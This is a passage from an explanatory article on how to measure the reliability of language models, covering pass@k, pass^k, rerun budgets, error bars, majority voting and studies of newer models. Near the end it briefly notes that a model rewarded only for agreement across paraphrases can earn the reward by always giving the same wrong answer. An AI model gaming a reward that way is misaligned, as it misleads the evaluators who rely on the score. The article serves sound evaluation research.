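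The results for all 200 questions are more useful. Each model behaved consistently but gave a wrong majority answer on 5.5 to 10% of questions. Claude was the most accurate of the four models and varied least, but 61% of its errors were of this kind, compared with 25% for Llama. Taking the most common of three answers therefore added only 0.1 to 2.0 points of accuracy. Mehta attributes these consistent errors to an early wrong step, which can send every run down the same path.

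Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed worked better. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, 87 to 88% of the accepted answers were marked correct, but only 54 to 62% of the questions got an accepted answer. Some of the improvement comes from leaving out harder questions. Gemini barely improved, from 72.2% correct on single runs to 73.4% when its runs agreed.

### Sixteen models and 100 programming problems

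A separate score for dependability is needed only if the most accurate models aren't always the most dependable. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models on Deterministic Programming Tasks* (Zhou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the two are related. The researchers took the 100 newest free problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and had 16 models attempt each one five times with a long prompt and five times with a short one, at a low temperature of 0.3. The site ran every program against its tests and accepted or rejected it.

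The team compared each model's pass rate (pass@1) with what they call its perfect stability rate, the share of problems it solved in all five runs. With five runs per problem, this is the same as pass^5. The two scores had a correlation of 0.985, where 1 would mean an exact straight-line relationship, so differences in pass rate accounted for about 97% of the variation in perfect stability.

Part of the reason is that the models' pass rates varied so widely, from 30% to 86%. Among models of similar ability, the pass rate was a weaker guide to consistency. With the long prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53.8% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 52.8%, but Claude solved 43 problems every time and Gemini solved 36. With the short prompt, Claude also solved more problems every time, 47 to Gemini's 33, but its pass rate was higher too.

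Zhou and colleagues give a less convincing example, reporting that GPT-4.1 had a higher pass rate than GPT-4.1-mini but a lower perfect stability rate (47.5% against 50.0%). The 47.5% can't be a count out of 100 problems, which would give a whole-number percentage. With the short prompt, the two models had the same pass rate and GPT-4.1 was more stable.

The gap between the two scores was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 17.8 points, but this overstates how erratic the model was. It solved 36% of the problems five times in a row, and those problems accounted for most of its successes. If it had been equally likely to solve every problem, it would have solved only about 4 or 5% of them five times in a row.

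Qwen-Turbo, one of the weakest models in the study, had the smallest gap, at 2.4 points. It passed 34.4% of runs and solved 32 problems every time. Its results varied so little because it failed most of the other problems every time.

The researchers also looked for signs that reasoning models are more consistent than other models of the same accuracy, and found none. With only four reasoning models in the study, they could easily have missed a real difference.

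### What a separate consistency score adds

For results that are simply right or wrong, a consistency score adds nothing once a tester has published both pass@k and pass^k. In *k* runs, an item can be right every time, wrong every time or mixed. The average share of items that are right every time is pass^k, the share that are wrong every time is 1 − pass@k, and the mixed items make up the difference between the two scores. With two runs, that difference is exactly the disagreement rate:

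agreement = 1 − (pass@2 − pass^2).

Publishing both scores is better than publishing agreement alone, because readers can then tell whether a model that answers consistently is right or wrong.

Agreement between answers can be measured even on questions whose correct answers are unknown. Mehta compared it with the model's stated confidence as a way to detect wrong answers. For a randomly chosen pair of questions, one answered correctly and one not, behaviour across five runs identified the failure 65 to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Stated confidence did so 48 to 55% of the time, about the same as chance. Disagreement is therefore a useful but far from dependable warning.

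Agents can also be inconsistent in ways that a right-or-wrong score doesn't capture. Rabanser and colleagues measure whether an agent takes the same actions in the same order on each run, and how much its cost and running time vary. An auditor may need to know that a refund went through the proper steps, and whoever pays the bills may care that one run costs ten times as much as another. But the researchers average these measures with outcome consistency into a single score, so an agent that always reaches the right result by different routes could look unreliable. They acknowledge that varied routes may be desirable in creative work, and suggest leaving the measure of actions out of the score there.

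### Choosing a measure

Pass@k is the natural measure when a program can check each answer and request another, as with mathematical proofs that software can verify or code with thorough tests. But it assumes that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose a model is right on 20% of runs and tries again until the checker accepts something. If the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, one accepted answer in six will be wrong. Retries also cost money. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends dividing the full cost, including failed attempts and the time people spend reviewing, by the number of successes. At 20% success, each correct answer takes five runs on average, and the cost of checking is extra.

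Pass@1 is the right figure for a single answer that nobody will check, as long as the test items resemble the real question. A person who reviews the answer before using it can tolerate a lower score. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their errors because programmers review the code. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone.

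When a model handles the same request repeatedly without supervision, pass^k is the better measure. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a test of agents that help maintain industrial equipment, uses it because retries are impractical in that setting. By default, however, the benchmark reports pass^1, which is identical to pass@1 and doesn't measure consistency across repeated attempts.

Many jobs involve a stream of different requests instead, and pass^k can mislead there. If four customers each ask a different, randomly chosen question, both imaginary models have a 66% chance of answering all four correctly. The first model's perfect consistency doesn't help, because each new question has a 10% chance of being one it always gets wrong. Only average accuracy affects the chance of success here. Consistency still makes the errors easier to deal with, since a company can find the questions that always fail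 and send them to a person.

The value of *k* should also match how the model will be used. An item with a 99.9% chance of success has a pass^4 of 99.6%. But if a company sends the same request 1,000 times a day, the chance of a day without an error is only 37%. The counting formula needs at least *k* runs, so it can't estimate pass^1000 from a handful.

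## How many runs and questions does a sound test need?

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions once each, and it gets 90 right. That score could be too high because the tester picked unusually easy questions, or because the model got lucky on questions it often gets wrong. Repeating the same 100 questions evens out the luck, but it doesn't correct for an easy selection.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items on a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. The tester wants to know the model's average over the whole pool. If a test has *N* items and the model attempts each one *R* times, then

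variance of the mean score = (variance between items)/*N* + (average variance within items)/(*N* × *R*).

The variance between items measures how much the model's chance of success differs from one item to another. The variance within an item is again *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of getting that item right. The standard error is the square root of the whole sum, and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

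### When extra runs help

More items shrink both parts of the formula, but more runs shrink only the second. The table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for three invented models that each average 90% correct.

| Invented model | 100 items, one run each | 100 items, five runs each | 500 items, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 90% of items, always wrong on 10% | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
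| Always right on 80% of items, right half the time on 20% | 5.9 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Right 90% of the time on every item | 5.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

For the model in the middle row, the variance between items is 0.04 and the average variance within items is 0.05. With 100 items and five runs of each, the total variance is 0.04/100 + 0.05/500 = 0.0005. Its square root is 2.2 percentage points, which gives a margin of 4.4 points.

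If a model always gives the same answer to the same item, extra runs don't make its score more precise, because the score depends only on which items the tester chose. If a model has the same chance of answering every item correctly, five runs of 100 items measure that chance as precisely as one run of 500. A tester who runs each item only once can't tell which kind of model they have.

New items would always be the better choice if they cost nothing, but someone has to write and check them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the best number of runs on a fixed budget:

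*R* = √((variance within / variance between) × (cost of a new item / cost of a run)).

Applying this method to the LeetCode results described earlier gives five runs per problem as the best choice if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as a run.

Reruns would have added little precision on that test. Even unlimited reruns would have narrowed the interval by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. On average, a model's five attempts at a problem all succeeded or all failed about 80% of the time, so there was little random variation to average out. The researchers warn that reruns could help more at a higher temperature or on a test with more problems of medium difficulty. In Miller's hypothetical example, where the chance of success varies evenly across problems from 0 to 100%, unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by 42%.

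Zhou and colleagues recommend running each item two or three times in a small pilot, which is enough to roughly estimate both variances, and then using the rest of the budget for new items. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) introduces a method for splitting a budget between new tasks and repeats, which gives narrower intervals when the repeats agree. With 1,100 answers per model configuration on a programming test, its intervals were typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

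All of this assumes that the tester cares about the wider pool of items. A company whose customers always send the same 20 requests only needs to know how the model does on those 20. The variance between items then drops out of the formula, and every extra run makes the estimate more precise.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness from the model's answers, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose the model's chance of success on true-or-false items is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which gives a variance between items of 1/12. At temperature zero, the model would always be right on items where its chance had been above 50% and always wrong on the rest. The variance between items would triple to 1/4, and rerunning the test could not reduce it.

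### Rewordings don't count as new items

If a tester writes four wordings of each of 50 items, the test has 200 questions but may contain much less information than 200 separate items. In the extreme case, a model gets all four wordings of an item right or all four wrong, so the last three add nothing. A score of 90% would then have a margin of error of 8.3 points, rather than the 4.2 points for 200 independent questions. Variants with changed names or numbers have the same problem, since a model that gets one wrong will often get the others wrong too.

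Real tests usually fall between these extremes. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests, with and without grouping related questions. One test, DROP, asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. On a mathematics test that asks each of 250 problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On the third, a reading test, it rose by about 10%.

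If every family of related questions is the same size, the tester can make the correction by averaging all the answers within each family, then computing the interval from those averages, with *N* as the number of families. Miller gives a formula for families of different sizes.

Repeated runs of one question also need to be grouped in the analysis. Zhou and colleagues found that treating all 495 of a model's answers as independent made the uncertainty intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems.

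*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual margin-of-error formula also often gives intervals that are far too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. For a perfect score on 20 items, it gives a margin of error of zero, although by the 3/*n* rule the failure rate could still be around 15%.

### Telling 90% from 80%

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%. Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of independent trials that each model needs:

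(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 196.

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the models are equal, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The middle bracket adds the variances of the two models' results, and 0.1 is the gap between them. With 100 trials per model, the chance of detecting this gap is only about 50%, and with 20 it is about 14%. Smaller gaps need far more trials because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 90% from 85% takes about 680 trials per model.

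Two hundred independent trials can be 200 different items run once each, or 200 runs of one item if the claim is only about that item. Twenty items run ten times each would usually provide much less information than 200 independent trials.

These figures assume that the tester compares only the two total scores. If both models answer the same items, the tester can compare them item by item, which usually needs fewer trials. An unusually easy set of items raises both scores, so most of that effect cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other.

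In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If a tester compares only two models' total scores from a single run, the scores have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

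Extra runs therefore help more when comparing models than when scoring one. Comparing models on the same questions mostly cancels out differences in difficulty, so much of the remaining uncertainty comes from random variation between runs. Across many tests, Wang found that this variation usually accounted for the larger part of the uncertainty in paired comparisons at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On one programming test at a temperature of 0.2, the choice of questions contributed more.

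Even comparing models on the same items may not be enough to rank them. Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models but couldn't reliably tell apart the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs.

### What reruns reveal

Published rankings often rest on one run per model. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models, most of them small, and ten ways of getting a model to reason, such as having it explore several lines of thought. They ran each combination they studied 30 times. On questions that require combining facts from different articles, the best reasoning method beat its closest rival in 77% of head-to-head runs, so someone who ran each method once could have missed the better one almost a quarter of the time. The best model beat its closest rival in 88% of head-to-head runs.

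The scores also varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. Few runs were good or bad throughout, and differences between whole runs explained only about 1% of the variation in scores on individual items. About a quarter of that variation remained unexplained after the team accounted for the test, the system, the item and other factors. Much of this is probably luck on single items, which partly averages out over a long test.

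*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* analyses 60,000 attempts by AI agents to fix real software bugs, and reports that an agent's single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the tester used. Many claimed improvements are no larger than this variation.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports task-level results from an October study in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 87 long professional tasks five times each. It passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. Its overall pass rate of 19.3% implies that it passed the other 12 in about two runs out of five on average. A single run of each task would typically have produced about 17 passes, without showing which ones the model could repeat.

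Five runs per task may still be too few. The team sorted results into pass, partial credit and fail, and 25% of the 87 tasks moved between these categories from run to run. In a separate round of five runs on 50 of the same tasks, 46% moved between categories. The margins of error of the two figures barely overlap, and the team doesn't identify a cause of the difference.

### Why recorded successes get worse

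Sediqin and colleagues also examined five newer models on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The models had 180 passes in total on their first runs, but in 68 of those cases the model failed the same task on a later run. Chance alone would produce a drop, so these failures don't by themselves show that the models had become worse.

A model might always pass 40 tasks, always fail another 40, and pass each of the remaining 20 half the time. One run will record about 50 passes, about ten of them by luck. A tester who reruns only those 50 tasks will see about 45 pass, and one who reruns only the 50 recorded failures will see about five pass, even though the model hasn't changed and its total across all 100 tasks is still about 50.

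The October study shows this pattern. On tasks where Claude's reruns disagreed, its average score fell by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the recorded run was a pass, and rose by 0.48 if it was a failure. These directions are almost guaranteed, since a score can't rise from a full pass or fall from a failure. Over all tasks, the changes nearly cancelled out.

A tester who wants to know how reliably a model can repeat an impressive result should leave out the run that drew attention to it and count only new runs. Otherwise, the estimate includes a run that the tester selected because it succeeded.

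### A test of letter counting

The following steps test whether a model can reliably count letters in words. They would also work for most other tasks with checkable answers if you changed the claim and the items.

1. Write down the claim before testing. Here it is that the model, without tools, correctly counts a given letter in a common English word at least 95% of the time.
2. Draw the items by a rule that someone else could follow. A program picks 200 words at random from a public list of common words with six to twelve letters. Each word must have at least one letter that appears more than once and at least one that appears only once. Nobody replaces words that look too easy.
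3. Verify the answer key. A program counts the letters, and a person checks some of the counts by hand.
4. Make variants. For each word, ask about one repeated letter and one that appears once, and put both questions in two wordings. This gives four questions per word and 800 in total. A model that always answers "one" will score only 50%.
5. Fix the exact model version, temperature, reasoning effort and system prompt, and record them with the date. Turn off web search and code, because a one-line program can count letters.
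6. Use a fresh conversation for every run, with any memory feature turned off.
7. Decide on the number of runs in advance. A pilot with two or three runs on 20 other words will show roughly how much the answers vary. This test uses five runs per question, or 4,000 answers. Stopping as soon as the score looks good would bias the result.
8. Grade blind. A program reads the number from each reply, and a person who can't see the model's name or the answer key decides what any unclear reply says. Set the rules for refusals and crashes beforehand. Extra items can't fix disagreement between graders, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on testing AI, points out.
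9. Report pass@1 and pass^5 with 95% intervals, computed from the averages for the 200 words. To compare two models, give both the same 800 questions and compute the interval for the difference, word by word.
10. Publish every question, reply and grade, including those from the pilot and from runs that crashed.

In this invented example, the model answers 740 of the 800 questions correctly in all five runs and each of the other 60 correctly in only one run. Its pass@1 is (740 × 5 + 60)/4,000 = 94%, and its pass^5 is 740/800 = 92.5%. It gets every question right at least once, though some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses.

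The intervals depend on how the 60 unreliable questions are spread over the words. If 30 words have one each and ten words have three each, the 95% interval for pass@1 runs from 92% to 96%, and the interval for pass^5 runs from 90% to 95%. This test can therefore neither confirm nor rule out the claim that the model is right at least 95% of the time.

A tester who treated the 4,000 answers as independent would get an interval of 93.3% to 94.7% for pass@1 and wrongly conclude that the claim was false. More runs would hardly help, because differences between runs account for only about 4% of the variance in this example. The tester needs more words. Using 800 would reduce the margin of error from two points to about one.

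## Are newer models more reliable, or only more capable?

Newer models solve harder problems, but they may not make fewer mistakes on easy ones. The best-known paper to conclude that they don't is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024). They compared 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI, ranging from a small version of GPT-3 to GPT-4, ten from Meta's LLaMA family, and twelve from BLOOM, an openly developed family.

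### What the 2024 study found

The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble words, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer science questions, and reformat material such as schedules and lists. The team gave each item a difficulty from 0 to 100, scaled to match how often people expected the average person to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored about 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored about 35. The team asked the questions in 15 wordings and sorted the replies into correct, wrong and avoidant (any reply that doesn't answer).

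Larger and more heavily trained models got more answers right, but most of the improvement came on medium and hard items. They failed more often on items that people find hard than on easy ones. On the easy items, GPT-4 was not clearly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no LLaMA model answered 60% of items correctly even at the lowest difficulty. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

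The newer models also avoided fewer questions. Early versions of GPT-3 often failed to give an answer, while GPT-4 nearly always gave one, but many of the old non-answers became wrong answers. Much of the early avoidance was irrelevant text rather than an admission of ignorance. The change still matters to users, because irrelevant text is easier to spot than a plausible mistake. People asked to check the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they considered easy.

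However, models trained to follow instructions gave steadier results across the 15 wordings, although some unstable areas remained. "Less reliable" in the title therefore means that users had almost no range of easy questions where they could count on a right answer, and that the models less often declined questions they couldn't answer. It doesn't mean that answers were less often right or more erratic.

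The study left out models that use tools or long reasoning. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues showed that OpenAI's o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which needs a third m, instead of "yummy". These are single chats, so they show that such failures still happened in late 2024 but not how often.

Newer models may be better at knowing their limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), four newer models each scored higher than older ones from the same families on a behavioural measure of honesty about what they know. This is weak evidence, because if age made no difference, all four results would still go in the same direction one time in eight.

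### Two years of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The team dropped another 24 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

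The researchers divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, broken tools and changed data formats. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. The researchers ran every task five times, wrote five rewordings of each and made tools fail 20% of the time in one set of runs. The overall score averages the first three parts. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous mistake.

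Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, and noticeably less than accuracy. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Some components of reliability improved much more than others. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. But their results on repeated runs were still only modestly consistent, and rewording a request still made many models perform worse.

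Better confidence estimates didn't always help identify failures. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence, its confidence matches its success rate exactly but doesn't show which tasks it failed. Models got better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

The overall score's design may make progress look slower than it is. Whether the agent gets the same result each time counts for only one ninth of the score. Another two ninths come from coping with broken tools and changed formats, where most models were already too close to the maximum to improve much.

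### More dependable on hard problems

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a more favourable result. The study evaluated three successive versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests ranging from expert mathematics to medical questions. Each run had a token limit of at least 5 million, far higher than usual. The study also used results from ten models on a set of hacking challenges.

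The researchers separated two kinds of progress, reach and reliability. A model's reach is the share of tasks it solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Its reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. If a model solves a task in four runs out of five, its reliability on that task is 80%.

Newer models had greater reach on all six tests and were more reliable on all of them except HealthBench, the medical test. HealthBench gives partial marks, and the team counted any score above the median of all attempts as solved, which is a looser standard than on the other tests.

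As a model's reach grows, it includes harder tasks, which the model will usually solve less often. That should lower its reliability, so the increase on five tests is more impressive than it looks. The estimated trend also accounts for each task's difficulty.

However, the study counted a run as a success if any answer submitted during it was right, and a model could submit up to 999. In half of the runs on the five main tests, the model also learned whether each answer was correct. A chatbot responding to a user's question usually gives one answer and isn't told whether it is right. When the team scored only the first or last answer in runs without this feedback, success rates fell on most tests. On HealthBench, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The results show that newer models more dependably find a right answer at some point during a long attempt,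 which is easier than dependably ending with one.

Results from a single attempt are more mixed. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (2026) tested models on writing code that describes computer chips. GPT-5 scored 50.5 on the paper's quality measure, well below the older GPT-4o's 68.0, and OpenAI's models moved clearly ahead only after several more releases. Even the top model scored 6.6 points lower on a single attempt than on the best of five.

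Two GPT-6 models that looked similar on one run differed greatly in reliability. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) reports that the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6 Sol's first scores on a set of 25 engineering problems overlapped. Over three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three. The same study also found two differences between older and newer Claude models, but only one appeared again when the researchers repeated the test.

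### The same gamble, over and over

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, measured stability on a question with no right answer. A model chooses between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens, a made-up currency, and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The team offered each guaranteed amount 50 times and estimated the amount at which the model was equally likely to choose either option. A low figure means that the model avoids risk, because it accepts much less than the ten tokens the gamble is worth on average.

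The researchers tested 15 OpenAI models across five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6. They measured how much the switching point varied between repeated runs, and how much it moved when they changed details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two options. Both kinds of variation shrank from one generation to the next, with a few exceptions among the smaller models. Within each generation, larger models also varied less.

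The choices themselves also changed. GPT-4.1's switching point was 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1's was 9.29, and GPT-5.6's was 9.49. Because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens, a model that prefers the gamble to 9 tokens but not to 10 has a switching point of about 9.5. GPT-5.6 therefore chose almost exactly as if it were comparing the sure amount with the gamble's expected value of 10 tokens.

Mikaelson and colleagues think this explains the greater stability, because rewording a question can change a judgement but not the result of a calculation. Older models also came closer to the calculated answer when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make calculating easier. But in some realistic scenarios where a low result would trigger a stated disaster, such as a bank's collapse, models stayed cautious and their choices also hardly moved. The team suggests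 that any single clear rule makes a model stable, not only the rule of maximising the average payoff.

The trend isn't universal. Across repeated runs, the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 varied by less than 0.04 tokens, while Claude Opus 5's varied by 0.31. (The paper describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four, but according to its figures it was the least stable.) GPT-5.6 Sol, though stable on this gamble, also treated risk differently when more money was involved. It ignored risk when the average payoff was $10 but accepted about 8% less to avoid it when the average was $10 million. That may be sensible, but it means that even a perfectly steady answer to one question may not predict the answer to a similar one.

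### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model can be wrong because it always makes the same mistake or because its answers scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure how much each contributes in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether a very capable AI would be more likely to pursue a wrong goal steadily or to fail in haphazard ways, as in an industrial accident. They split error into two parts:

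error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part of the error, the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. The team calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is zero if the model always makes the same mistakes, and close to one if nearly all its error comes from variance.

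For an item with only right and wrong results, the split is easy to work out. If the model is right with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p*, and

1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

If a model is right 90% of the time, its error of 0.10 consists of 0.01 bias and 0.09 variance. At 10%, the error rises to 0.90, with 0.81 bias and the same variance. The team used this kind of calculation for programming tasks, where each software test passes or fails. For multiple-choice questions, it mainly used a version based on the probabilities the models assigned to the options, and other versions gave similar results.

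The researchers collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. For the multiple-choice questions, they also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance there reflects some sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance.

The clearest pattern was that more of the error came from variance on questions that led models to reason longer. Such questions tend to be harder, so the team also compared runs of the same question. When a model reasoned longer than it usually did on that question, its errors were much more scattered, although its accuracy was about the same. Deliberately raising the reasoning effort, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced the share of error from variance for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning in a single run may therefore be a sign that the model is having difficulty.

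Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones on both easy and hard questions. On easy questions, the errors that remained were more systematic in the larger models. On the hardest questions, they were as scattered as in the smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. As model size increased, bias on hard questions fell faster than variance.

The result for easy questions fits the scores on Humanity's First Exam, where the best model's few errors seem to come mostly from a handful of prompts that it usually gets wrong. Rerunning an easy question may therefore reveal less about a strong model than about a weak one, because the strong model's mistakes tend to repeat.

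### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the measures. Suppose several generations of models get steadily better at one item. The table scores each generation by the chance that all five runs are right, by the outcome consistency score that Rabanser and colleagues use, and by the share of error that comes from variance.

| Chance that one run is right | All five runs right | Outcome consistency | Share of error from variance |
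|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.36 | 20% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 80% | 33% | 0.36 | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.81 | 95% |

Each row improves on the one above, and the first score always rises. But outcome consistency starts at 1, because a model that always fails is perfectly consistent, and falls to 0 before it recovers. The last column makes the best model look the most haphazard because it shows only how the remaining errors divide, not how many there are. So a larger model that Hägele and colleagues call more incoherent on hard questions may still be right more often on each of them.

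*Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) contains a real example. Models in the study had to find flaws in written requirements, the statements of what a new system must do. GPT-4o found between 0 and 7% of the flaws, and GPT-5.5 found between 13 and 63%. The newer model varied far more, but even its worst result beat GPT-4o's best. The same effect may partly explain why Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team itself suggests that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

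Reliability, in the everyday sense of getting the right answer every time, rises largely because accuracy does. If a model's chance of success on every item rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of being right five times in a row rises from 59% to 77%. In the LeetCode study described earlier, differences in accuracy explained nearly all the differences in how many problems the models solved every time. Customers benefit from fewer errors whatever the cause. A score that corrected for accuracy could show whether models have also become more consistent than their accuracy alone would imply. Outcome consistency can't show this, because it depends directly on the success rate.

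Comparisons over time can't fully separate the effects of release date and capability, because newer models tend to be more capable. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models hold firm when users push them, reports a rank correlation of 0.92 between capability and release date across 54 models. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank the models in exactly the same order.

The studies also used different tasks. McFadyen and colleagues tested problems near the limit of what models can do, where there was a lot of room for improvement. Rabanser and colleagues tested long jobs with tools, in which one odd step can change everything after it. Models can become steady on the gamble by learning the obvious calculation behind it. Only Zhou and colleagues followed easy items, such as short sums and anagrams, over several generations, and the newest model they tested was GPT-4.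 Scores on Humanity's First Exam suggest that today's leading models do far better on many such tasks, but that exam tested only one generation, so it can't show a trend.

### When a vote helps

If a model's answers vary, an obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability *p*. The chance that at least three of five independent runs are right is

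*p*³ × (10 − 15*p* + 6*p*²).

| Chance that one run is right | Chance that a vote of five is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 20% | 6% |

Voting across repeated runs raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions it usually gets wrong. With more runs, accuracy on each question moves closer to 100% or to zero.

Majority voting can lower a model's accuracy even when its average is above 50%. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test and has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 40% chance on each of the other 60. A single run gets 60 right on average. Taking the majority answer from five runs gets almost all of the first 40 right but only about 19 of the other 60, for a total of just under 59 with five times as many runs.

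Voting can work at lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers, because the right answer only has to be the most common one. If a model gives the right number 40% of the time and each of three wrong numbers 20% of the time, a large enough vote will nearly always pick the right one.

Hägele and colleagues tested a related method, which averages the probabilities from several answers instead of counting votes. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a graduate-level science test and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Each doubling of the group size halved the variance, but the bias didn't change. Averaging therefore makes the model's typical answer steadier but doesn't correct it if it's wrong.

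Repeated mistakes limit how much voting can help strong models on familiar tasks. They are the reason majority votes added little accuracy in Mehta's tests and would have failed on some versions of the Alice problem. Voting over several wordings of a question might work better than voting over reruns, because answers tend to differ more between wordings, but it can't help if most wordings lead to the same mistake.

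Agents often can't use a vote because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, many actions in the real world are impossible to undo. A company can collect five answers to a question and keep the most common one, but it can't send a customer five refunds and keep only one of the results.

### Code and further training

A model can count and do arithmetic by writing a short program and having a computer run it. A correct program gives the right letter count for a word every time. Using a program also keeps small errors from building up over a long task such as the Tower of Hanoi, because the model only has to get the method right and the computer carries out the moves.

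Claude solved Sotala's sliding puzzle once it wrote a program, and several models did well when Lawsen asked for a Tower of Hanoi program. These results are encouraging, but both tests had very few trials, and neither measured how often models get everyday sums or letter counts wrong with and without code.

Code also doesn't prevent other kinds of mistake. The model still has to recognise that a task needs a program, which Claude at first didn't, and interpret the question correctly. If it takes the wrong numbers from the question, the program will multiply them correctly but the answer will still be wrong. Weeraman's car question requires no computation, so a program wouldn't help. Cropping and enlarging a picture may help a model count the steaming mugs, but the model still has to recognise steam.

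Further training can make a model use an ability more dependably, as extra reinforcement learning did in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison. Someone with a familiar task needs that dependability, but the training covered business tasks, so the gain may differ in size for tasks involving sums or pictures.

A developer could also reward a model for giving the same answer to every paraphrase of a question. But if the reward depends only on agreement, a model can earn it by always giving the same wrong answer. A model that gets four of five wordings right can reach full agreement either by correcting the fifth answer or by changing the other four to match it. The reward therefore also has to depend on correctness, which is easy to check for sums but hard to check for questions without a known answer.

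Higher agreement after such training would be weak evidence of better reliability if the test used the same kinds of rewording as the training. The Llama model that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on the Alice problem learned the problem's template but not the idea behind it. A fair test would use new wordings and new items, and measure accuracy as well as agreement.
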